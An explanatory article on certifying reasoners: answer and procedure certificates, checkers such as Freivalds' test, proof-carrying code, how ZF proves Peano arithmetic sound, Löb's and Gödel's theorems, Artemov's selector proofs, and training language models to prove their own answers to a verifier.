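# Can a stronger verifier certify a weaker AI system's reasoning, and does the certificate survive modification?

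## What does it mean to certify a reasoner?

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that an answer is correct, or that a system has some stated property, which a person can check without trusting whoever produced it. The prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the verifier checks it. Either can be a person, a program or an AI model. A verifier that also supervises or trains the system it checks is called an overseer. A reasoner is anything that draws conclusions, such as a logical theory with its axioms, a program that classifies numbers or a language model working through a contract. Logicians, computer scientists and AI researchers have all asked whether a more capable verifier can establish that a less capable reasoner draws correct conclusions. AI adds a difficulty because developers keep changing their systems. They retrain them, compress them to run on cheaper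 hardware and sometimes let them rewrite their own code, so a certificate for one version may not apply to the next.

Suppose a program classifies whole numbers as prime or composite. Given 91, it outputs "composite" along with the factors 7 and 13. The user can confirm the answer with one multiplication, since 7 times 13 is 91 and neither factor is 1, without knowing how the program produced it or whether the program is right about other numbers. The factors are an answer certificate, which is a certificate for one output. Certifying that the program is right about every number requires an argument about the program itself, because there are infinitely many numbers to check. A procedure certificate covers every output a system could give within a stated range.

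Both kinds need a specification, the exact statement of what the certificate is supposed to establish. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, set out a standard form for answer certificates. A precondition φ describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition ψ describes what a correct output looks like. The program returns an output y for the input x and adds a witness w, which is the evidence. The checker tests a relation W between the three, and somebody has to prove, once, that passing the test is enough:

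φ(x) and W(x, y, w) together imply ψ(x, y).

For 91, the witness is the pair of factors, and the implication is obvious. For greatest common divisors, an example that Alkassar and colleagues use, the implication needs an argument. Given 91 and 35, a program outputs 7 with the witness 2 and −5. The checker confirms that 7 divides both numbers and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 7 and cannot be larger than 7. The user now knows that 7 is the greatest common divisor without having searched for a larger one. A failed check is less informative, because the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and the witness bad.

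A checking procedure is sound if it rejects false claims, either always or with a stated probability. It is complete if a prover with a true claim can get that claim accepted. Freivalds' test for matrix products, for example, rejects false claims with a stated probability. To check whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing five independent rounds is at most 1 in 32. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies these ideas to a person questioning a language model, and allows for the person getting some checks wrong. With such mistakes possible, each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another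 chance to fail. A trained model used as a verifier also makes both kinds of mistake. In the scheme of *Verify to Amplify* (2026), where a learned verifier approves reasoning step by step, accepting a bad step can produce a wrong argument, while rejecting a good one can lead to the answer "I don't know".

Logicians also call a theory or a reasoner sound when what it concludes is true. Certifying that a reasoner is sound means producing a procedure certificate whose specification is that the reasoner's conclusions are true. This doesn't establish how many questions the reasoner can answer. For example, a program that outputs "composite" only for even numbers above 2, and otherwise outputs nothing, is sound, but it outputs nothing for 91, which is also composite.

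### What the two kinds of certificate cost

LEDA, a software library of graph and geometry algorithms begun in 1989, has a thirty-year record of both kinds, which Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recount in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*. Some of the early programs were wrong. One that tested whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines rejected some networks that can. Around 1995 the developers adopted witnesses throughout, so this program now returns either such a drawing or a known obstruction to one. By 2010, no one had found an error in the graph algorithms for several years.

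Users still had to trust the checkers, which the developers considered too simple to get wrong. Formal verification of the checker for matchings (sets of edges that share no endpoints) showed that it never tested whether the edges in the answer belonged to the graph. That checker fits on a page, while the program whose matchings it checks has 330 lines. The researchers considered verifying the program too, but estimated that it would take several person-years and did not attempt it. About a decade later, Abdulaziz and colleagues reported that a formal proof of the underlying algorithm was largely finished.

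Certifying a procedure is easier when the property to be proved is modest. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a method that lets an operating system safely run untrusted code inside its kernel. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The recipient then computes, from the delivered code, a logical statement that the code is safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. For small programs that filter network traffic, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then ran without further supervision. The supplier has to find the proof because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such questions for every program. The policy in the paper's worked example concerns which parts of memory the code may read and write,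 so a filter could satisfy it and still select the wrong traffic.

### Where a stronger verifier comes from

Most research on overseeing AI assumes that the verifier is weaker than the system it oversees. Supervising such systems is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a common definition from Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which the supervised systems may outperform their human supervisors. The same paper reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. The theory borrows from interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a limited verifier who does not trust it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that this work has mostly studied gaps in computing resources and offers less insight into how truthful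 but slanted evidence can mislead a human judge.

The opposite arrangement is nonetheless common in practice. In rubric-based training, a model writes answers, a judge model scores them against a checklist, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that existing systems rely mainly on proprietary or large judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Variation in Verification* that developers often use the strongest available models to check the work of others. Some training schemes deliberately build a stronger overseer, for instance by amplification, which lets a person or model consult many copies of a weaker model. An overseer also has an advantage unrelated to ability, because it runs the system it is checking. *Efficient Scalable Oversight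 via Rewinding* (2026) uses this control to let the verifier return the prover to an earlier point in the exchange, which nobody can do to an outside party.

"Stronger" can mean that the verifier has more axioms, more computing power or more relevant knowledge. Extra axioms let a theory prove statements that the weaker theory cannot. Extra computing power allows longer calculations and wider searches. A larger language model is stronger in roughly this way, though it has usually learned more facts as well. Relevant knowledge is information about the question at hand, such as an accounting rule, the contents of a patient's file, or the reason a system chose its output.

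A verifier can have computing power, strong axioms or relevant knowledge without having the other two. An old laptop can check proofs in a very strong set theory, while a supercomputer may be restricted to the axioms of school arithmetic, and neither has the information in a patient's file. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between power and knowledge in language models. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and experts judged 1,200 model responses to these and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Models then graded the responses, and their agreement with the experts was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. On questions that the large model GPT-4o could not answer itself, its agreement with the experts in choosing between two responses was only 0.16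 when it worked from its own answer. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, given an expert's reference answer, could grade better than GPT-4o without one. But a wrong reference was worse than none. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, its agreement was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

A small judge can also work better in training than a larger one. Xie and colleagues froze a model of 1.7 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to read verdicts off its internal states. With this judge, training raised another model's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. With a judge of 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. The classifier had learned from labels produced by GPT-4o, so the small judge in effect got some of its grading skill from a larger model.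 The result is therefore better evidence that grading skill doesn't depend only on size than that small judges need no help from large ones.

### Checking and finding

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding one, and most uses of certificates depend on this. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find 89, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) represents reasoning as a network, with intermediate conclusions as points and valid inferences as arrows. Producing an argument means finding a route from the premises to the conclusion, while checking it only requires confirming that each arrow on the given route exists.

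The saving depends on the claim. Zhang and colleagues consider an organiser who tests whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by checking one of its requirements at random. If exactly one of 100 requirements is violated, a single check misses it 99 times in 100. Drawing afresh each time, the organiser needs 299 checks to bring the chance of a miss under 5 percent, so it would be quicker to check all 100. Unlike many claims that something exists, a claim that nothing is wrong anywhere may have no short witness unless somebody finds a trick like the one for common divisors.

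The effort needed to check an answer also varies within one field. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares tasks on DNA sequences. A model can check a proposed complementary strand position by position. A proposed reading frame, the stretch that a cell could translate into protein, may pass several quick tests and fail only on a longer scan. Even so, several models could tell good reading frames from bad ones, though almost none could produce a good one. A check that is easy for a program can also be hard for a person. Comparing two entries in a timetable is easy, as Zhang and colleagues note, but a long proof may exceed a reader's attention regardless of any theoretical bound on its length.

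A stronger verifier therefore helps more on some tasks than on others. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a verifier from another family, the same size as the model being checked, detected errors on a multiple-choice knowledge test as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia, the stronger verifier did better, presumably because it knew facts that the model being checked did not.

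### What can change

Someone can modify the reasoner's code or weights, by retraining or compressing it, or alter its axioms. Its inputs can drift, its specification can change because people want something else from it, and the checker can be replaced or turn out to be flawed.

The certificate for 91 survives most of these changes, because 7 × 13 is still 91 even if the program is entirely rewritten. Alkassar and colleagues note more generally that a checker works with any program that supplies witnesses, so how the program found an answer doesn't matter to the user. A new specification can make a certificate useless. The product 9 × 10 certifies that 90 is composite, but it doesn't help if the user now wants prime factors. A procedure certificate is easier to invalidate because its argument is about a particular program. If one line of that program changes, the old proof no longer applies,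 and the owner needs recertification, which means establishing the property again for the changed system. Adding axioms is an intermediate case. Every old proof still works because the old axioms remain, but a certificate that all of the old theory's theorems are true does not cover the new theorems.

In all these cases, a certificate covers only what its argument addresses. For example, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with machine-checked proofs, report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009. In the same period, they found defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, and small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume to be correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor,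 about 1,200 lines of startup code, and the hardware.

In a newer case, ten AI agents built a file-compression program and proved, in the proof language Lean, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem applies only to data under one gigabyte, so it does not cover a change to a larger file. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes how another AI agent attacked the program over a weekend with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that every such proof assumes to be correct.

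The rule can also help a certificate survive modification, because its argument may cover changes in advance. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the recipients of code do not need to know whether someone tampered with it on the way, because they accept altered code only if it still obeys the safety policy. A proof that covers every network whose weights lie within some distance of the current ones would still hold after any retraining that stays within that distance. For any certification method, we therefore need to find out which changes its argument covers.

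## Can a stronger logical theory prove a weaker one sound?

A logical theory is an unusually simple reasoner to certify because it consists entirely of explicit axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and a program can check whether a list is a proof. A soundness certificate for a theory must show that every provable sentence is true, including those nobody has proved yet.

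The usual example of a weak theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which concerns the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms are elementary, such as x + 0 = x. The powerful ones are the induction axioms: if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a given formula is one of them.

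The axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) guarantee, among other things, that there is an infinite set, that the subsets of any set form a set, and that the members of any set that have a stated property form a set. Mathematicians can translate nearly all of ordinary mathematics into ZF, including all of PA. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF gives ZFC. Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that most mathematicians accept ZFC as their official foundation but cannot state its axioms precisely.

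### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so logicians can give each one a code number. A formula of arithmetic, abbreviated □A, can then express that the sentence A has a proof in a theory T. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), often written Con(T), expresses that T is consistent.

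By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, a consistent theory T cannot prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, if T has enough arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that this result is about proofs within T. It does not rule out showing that T is consistent by other means, which people can do for many theories.

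Soundness requires more than consistency, because a theory can avoid contradicting itself and still be wrong. The soundness schema for T is the family of sentences

□A → A,

one for each sentence A. In 1955 Martin Löb proved a theorem about these sentences: if T proves □A → A, then T already proves A.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for PA and ZF.

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can verify the finite computation that checks the proof of A.
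- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because anyone with proofs of A → B and of A can join them and add B as a last line.
- T proves □A → □□A. This amounts to carrying out the argument for the first fact inside T, which takes about a dozen pages.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any A, the lemma supplies a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S has a proof in T, then A". Now suppose that T proves □A → A. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives A in twelve lines, each of which T proves:

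1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → A), which is half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 2 by the first fact.
4. □S → □(□S → A), from line 3 by the second fact.
5. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 4 by the second fact again.
6. □S → □□S, by the third fact.
7. □S → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, by assumption.
9. □S → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
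11. □S, from line 10 by the first fact.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

The textbook compares this with a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, based on the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The joke moves freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true. Provability doesn't normally allow this, since T cannot in general get from □A to A. The assumption in line 8 allows it for one sentence, which leads to a proof of that sentence.

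Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. Because T proves that 0 = 1 is false, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

A theory that proved its entire soundness schema would prove every sentence, because it can prove □A → A (if A is provable, then A is true) only when it already proves A. The implication then adds no assurance. For example, PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, a true statement about certain sequences of whole numbers, so it also cannot prove that the theorem is true if PA proves it. An agent that has to approve a successor with the same axioms faces the same limit.

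### How set theory proves PA sound

ZF can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, but PA cannot. If PA had a formula that defined truth, that formula would satisfy the three facts about □, and PA would prove "if A is true, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove every sentence.

The proof in ZF begins by constructing the natural numbers. The empty set serves as 0, and the successor of n is n ∪ {n}. The axiom of infinity supplies a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, and the smallest such set is ℕ, the set of natural numbers. The proof then defines addition and multiplication on ℕ in the usual way, starting with x + 0 = x.

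The definition of truth starts with simple sentences and builds up to complex ones. An equation is true if both sides denote the same member of ℕ. "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and "for all x, A(x)" is true if A(n) is true for every n in ℕ.

The next step is to show that the axioms are true. The elementary ones are true because of how addition and multiplication were defined. For an induction axiom, suppose that 0 has some property and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. In ZF, the numbers with the property form a set. This set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, and ℕ is the smallest such set, so every number has the property.

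Finally, the rules of inference preserve truth. For example, if A and A → B are both true, then so is B. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every PA proof is therefore true, so no PA proof ends in 0 = 1.

This certificate covers all of PA's theorems in a single argument. Computing power alone could not replace it, because checking every PA proof of up to a billion lines would establish nothing about longer ones. The argument doesn't need all of ZF; Chow notes that much weaker axioms are enough, provided they let us treat arithmetical formulas of any complexity as meaningful statements about numbers.

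Logicians can certify ZF in much the same way from a stronger theory. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, September 2026) proves ZF consistent in the type theory that underlies the proof language Lean. A type theory is a formal system in which every object has a type and proofs are objects. Logicians already knew that Lean's type theory could prove this with an axiom of choice. Carneiro assumed only excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

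The proof represents a set as a tree whose main branches are the set's members. Most of ZF's axioms are then fairly easy to verify. The exception is Replacement, the axiom that if a relation pairs each member of a set with exactly one object, some set contains all those objects. Building that set as a tree requires a function that produces the objects, and without choice, a Lean proof that the objects exist does not provide one. Carneiro shows that either the trees satisfy Replacement anyway, or some level in the hierarchy of trees is already a structure in which all of ZF's axioms hold. In both cases ZF's axioms hold in some structure and the rules preserve truth, so ZF proves no contradiction. If ZF is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove this type theory consistent.

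The formal proof takes about 2,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's Claude models proposed several of its main constructions and wrote most of the code. Some earlier arguments in the project were wrong, and one gap in a pen-and-paper proof was found only during formalisation. Lean checked the finished proof, so the theorem doesn't depend on the models having reasoned well. However, Lean's own type theory also needs a justification, usually from a set theory stronger than ZFC.

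### What happens when the weaker theory changes

If someone removes axioms from PA, every proof in the smaller theory is still a PA proof, so ZF's certificate still covers it. But the smaller theory may prove less. For instance, without the induction axioms, the usual version of PA cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers.

Adding definitions is also safe, as long as they don't assume anything PA can't prove. For example, if "prime" is added as an abbreviation for a longer formula, replacing the word with the formula throughout a proof gives a proof in PA. But "let c be the largest prime" assumes that a largest prime exists. PA proves that there is none, so this addition makes the theory inconsistent.

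Now suppose the new axiom is Con(PA). PA does not prove it, so the old certificate doesn't cover the enlarged theory, but a short new argument does. ZF proves that every theorem of PA is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove 0 = 1, so Con(PA) is true. The enlarged theory therefore has true axioms and truth-preserving rules, which makes it sound. The owner can then add the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent and repeat the argument, and so on.

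ZF can prove in advance that any theory whose axioms are all true of ℕ is sound, so after an axiom is added to PA, ZF needs to check only the new one. But ZF may be unable to check it. Con(ZF), the statement that no whole number codes a ZF proof of 0 = 1, is about whole numbers, so it could be added to PA. If ZF is consistent, PA + Con(ZF) is sound, but ZF cannot certify it, because that would require ZF to prove its own consistency. Lean's type theory with excluded middle can still verify Con(ZF), by Carneiro's theorem.

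Finally, suppose the new axiom is ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA is inconsistent. The resulting theory is consistent, because if adding ¬Con(PA) to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the axiom is false, so the theory is not sound. ZF's soundness proof fails for this theory at the step that requires the axioms to be true.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is wrong about a program that goes through all PA proofs in order and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. The program never halts, but the theory proves that it does. For any particular number of steps, the theory also proves that the program has not halted by then. These theorems do not contradict each other, because ruling out any finite list of step numbers leaves open that the program halts at a later one. Checking the theory only for contradictions would therefore never reveal the error.

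A change to a theory can therefore preserve its consistency but destroy its soundness. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) points out that Lean can construct a model of the theory formed by adding to ZFC the statement that ZFC is inconsistent. A model is a structure in which all of a theory's axioms hold, so Lean can prove this theory consistent even though the added axiom is false if ZFC is consistent.

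A consistency certificate still guarantees that some kinds of theorem are true. If a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves that every number passes some test that a program can carry out, then every number does pass. A number that failed would make the theory inconsistent, because the steps of the test could be turned into a proof of the failure within the theory. So PA + ¬Con(PA) is reliable when it proves that a program never produces a forbidden output, but not when it proves that a program eventually finishes.

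Soundness also survives the addition of any true axiom, while consistency may not. Let T be PA + ¬Con(PA). T is consistent, so Con(T) is true. But T proves that PA is inconsistent, and since T contains all of PA's axioms, it also proves that T is inconsistent. Adding the true sentence Con(T) to T therefore creates a contradiction. This makes a soundness certificate more useful than a consistency certificate for a theory that is expected to grow.

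### Who certifies the stronger theory?

ZF's certificate for PA is only as reliable as ZF. Certifying ZF takes a still stronger theory, which needs its own certificate. One exercise in the textbook is to explain why a consistency proof for ZFC in a stronger theory would hardly reassure someone who doubts ZFC. Similarly, ZF's proof that PA is sound would hardly reassure someone who doubts PA. ZF can translate every PA proof, so a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZF, and ZF would then prove everything, including that PA is sound.

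Some mathematicians have had such doubts. In a 2010 lecture that Chow describes, the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said he seriously suspected that someone might find an inconsistency in PA. About a year later, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that even a small part of a weaker arithmetic is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

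Chow replies to the regress that every proof assumes something, so the demand for a certificate at each level would never end, even without Gödel's theorems. A theory that certified itself would not satisfy a doubter either, because an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency. But for someone who already relies on ZF, its certificate for PA shows that trusting PA adds no further risk.

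Someone who doubts a system can also look for a verifier that is stronger only in the respect the proof requires. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in a system that is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It combines a very weak arithmetic with one principle that PA cannot prove. Chow explains the principle using nested lists, such as [[ ], [ ]], which contain only other lists. The principle is that, under a suitable ordering of certain such lists, any sequence in which each list is smaller than the one before must end. Gentzen assigned each PA proof a position in this ordering and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be used to construct another at a lower position. A single proof of a contradiction would therefore lead to an endless descending sequence, which the principle rules out.

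A person can examine Gentzen's principle without accepting infinite sets or the whole of PA. Gödel later gave another consistency proof using functions that take other functions as inputs. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) argues that someone who doubts the ordinary notion of an arbitrary natural number, and also rejects the principles behind both proofs, has to doubt PA's consistency too. These results let people choose which assumption to trust, but they don't end the regress.

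### Attempts to let a theory certify itself

Gödel's theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic and to a particular way of expressing consistency, and logicians have tried changing each. Dan Willard's self-verifying theories, which he surveys in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), prove forms of their own consistency but cannot prove that every pair of whole numbers has a product.

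Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, keeps PA as it is and changes how consistency is expressed. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but they are also true of larger structures, called non-standard models, which have extra, infinite "numbers" after the ordinary ones. In some of these models, an extra number satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", though it doesn't correspond to any actual proof. Artemov argues that Con(PA), the sentence that no x codes a proof of 0 = 1, is therefore a stronger claim than consistency. He would replace it with a scheme that has a separate sentence for each ordinary number: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

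PA can prove each of these sentences by a finite check. Artemov wants a uniform method, which he calls a selector proof. As *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines it, this is a pair. The selector, s, is a program that writes a proof of the scheme's nth sentence when given n. The other part is a single PA proof that the selector always works:

for all x, s(x) is a PA proof that x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1.

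Artemov's selector adapts the ZF argument. PA cannot define truth for all sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Given a PA proof, the selector finds the most complex sentence in it and picks a definition of truth that covers it. The selector then writes a proof that every line is true by this definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so the given proof cannot end in 0 = 1.

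However, *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a much simpler selector. It tests whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the selector writes out the test as a formal proof of that fact. If n does, the selector still derives that n does not code such a proof, since anything follows from a contradiction. Every theory with basic arithmetic and recognisable axioms, even an inconsistent one, can prove that this selector works for its own consistency scheme. So the existence of a selector proof does not show that a theory is consistent.

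Artemov discusses the same trick and rules it out by also requiring an informal mathematical argument that explains why no proof ends in a contradiction. The formal version then confirms only that this argument uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on informal judgement. Logicians have to decide which formulas really express consistency, because PA proves an artificial version due to J. Barkley Rosser. This is a reasonable point about interpreting Gödel, but Artemov's approach doesn't provide a certificate for someone who distrusts PA. The convincing part is the informal argument, which relies on PA's own axioms.

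The scheme is also weaker than the single sentence. Grobner shows that a consistent theory of this kind can contain every sentence in its own consistency scheme and also the statement that it is inconsistent. Neither Grobner nor Artemov disputes Gödel's theorem.

Something similar is true of soundness. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n does code a proof of A, then PA proves A, and if it doesn't, PA can prove that it doesn't. PA can therefore handle answer certificates one at a time. A procedure certificate would need the general statement that A is true if any proof of it exists. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only when it already proves A.

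*Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(W). PA meets this condition for itself because Con(PA) → Con(PA) is a tautology. But PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. If it did, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Then PA + Con(PA), which has Con(PA) as an axiom, would prove its own consistency and violate Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. ZF, however, can certify PA + Con(PA) with a few extra lines.

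## Is it enough to check each answer?

ZF can certify PA because PA's axioms are written down and ZF can prove each one true. A large language model has no such list of axioms. But a user who only wants correct answers can check each answer instead of certifying the model.

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) applied this idea to ordinary software. Their checker judges whether a program's output is right for a given input. It must almost always accept the output if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject it if this particular output is wrong.

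### Checks that cost less than the work

Checking a matrix product can take much less computation than calculating it. Freivalds' test checks whether C is the product of A and B by comparing A(Bx) with Cx for a random column x of zeros and ones. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. If x is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the test misses the error. If x is (0, 1), A(Bx) is (22, 50) but Cx is (22, 51), which reveals it. Of the four possible columns, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error.

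A wrong C of any size passes the test with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dx is 0. The entry of Dx in the same row as d equals d times the jth entry of x, plus a remainder that depends only on the other entries of x. With those other entries fixed, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two values can make it 0. The verifier picks each value half the time, so it misses the error at most half the time.

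After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 trials take at most 60 million. However, the verifier must choose x after receiving C. In the small example, someone who knew that x would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

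A checker can also test the program on related inputs, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Suppose a program reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program's answer always agrees with the secret choice. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network it came from, so the program can only guess and will almost certainly give a wrong answer at least once in 20 rounds.

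### Interactive proofs

An exchange like this, in which a verifier poses challenges and a prover responds, is an interactive proof. Interactive proofs can establish much more than the correctness of a matrix product. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) explains that they cover exactly the class of problems called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may need an impractically long time. One example is deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A powerful prover can convince a verifier of the answer even though the verifier could never search all the continuations. *iSMC* (2026) brings interactive certification to a model checker, a program that tests whether a hardware or software design has a required property.

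Some certificates can be checked without the prover and verifier exchanging messages. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. False claims may also have certificates that the verifier would accept, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. Unlike the argument for Freivalds' test, this guarantee therefore assumes that the prover's computing power is limited.

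### Training a model to prove its answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra tests, but this doesn't settle whether 42 is right. Amit and colleagues propose training models to convince a verifier of each answer. People write the verifier by hand and prove that, whatever the prover does, the probability of the verifier accepting a wrong answer is at most some small number s. A model's verifiability, β, is the share of inputs on which the verifier accepts its answer. The model answers correctly at least β − s of the time, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most s of the time.

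Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce examples of successful exchanges with the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts its weights only after the verifier accepts one. This second method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

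They tested both on greatest common divisors, using a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of multipliers, like the 2 and −5 that certify 7 as the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35. The verifier for this task never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
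| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Proofs were much harder for the model to learn than answers. After plain transcript learning, it gave correct answers without a valid proof on 38.5 percent of inputs, and a user who required proofs would have had to discard those answers. Verifier feedback helped but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. Including the first few steps of the calculation in the training examples helped most. The resulting models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned more than how to write out those steps.

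Each of these models does only one task, and each new task needs its own verifier and training. But training on a checker's verdicts has spread well beyond arithmetic. Amit and colleagues point to a later variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that developers widely use to train large language models.

### Letting nothing out without a proof

A developer can release a model's answer to users only if it comes with a proof that the checker accepts. If the check fails, the user can ask again or try another model.

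Proof-carrying code, Necula and Lee's method for running untrusted programs, is a gate of this kind, and a supplier cannot pass it with a valid proof about some other program. If an AI system wrote the program, the proof is an answer certificate for the AI system, because it covers one of the system's outputs. It is also a procedure certificate for the program, because it covers everything the program could do, so the user can run the program on new inputs without checking each result against the safety policy.

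*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on AI-written verified code, argues that people can no longer review all the code AI systems produce, and that machine-checked proofs are one of the few safeguards that can keep up. Its techniques narrow the gap between a written specification and verified code but do not close it.

Mathematical proofs for such a gate have become much easier to obtain. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, as Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

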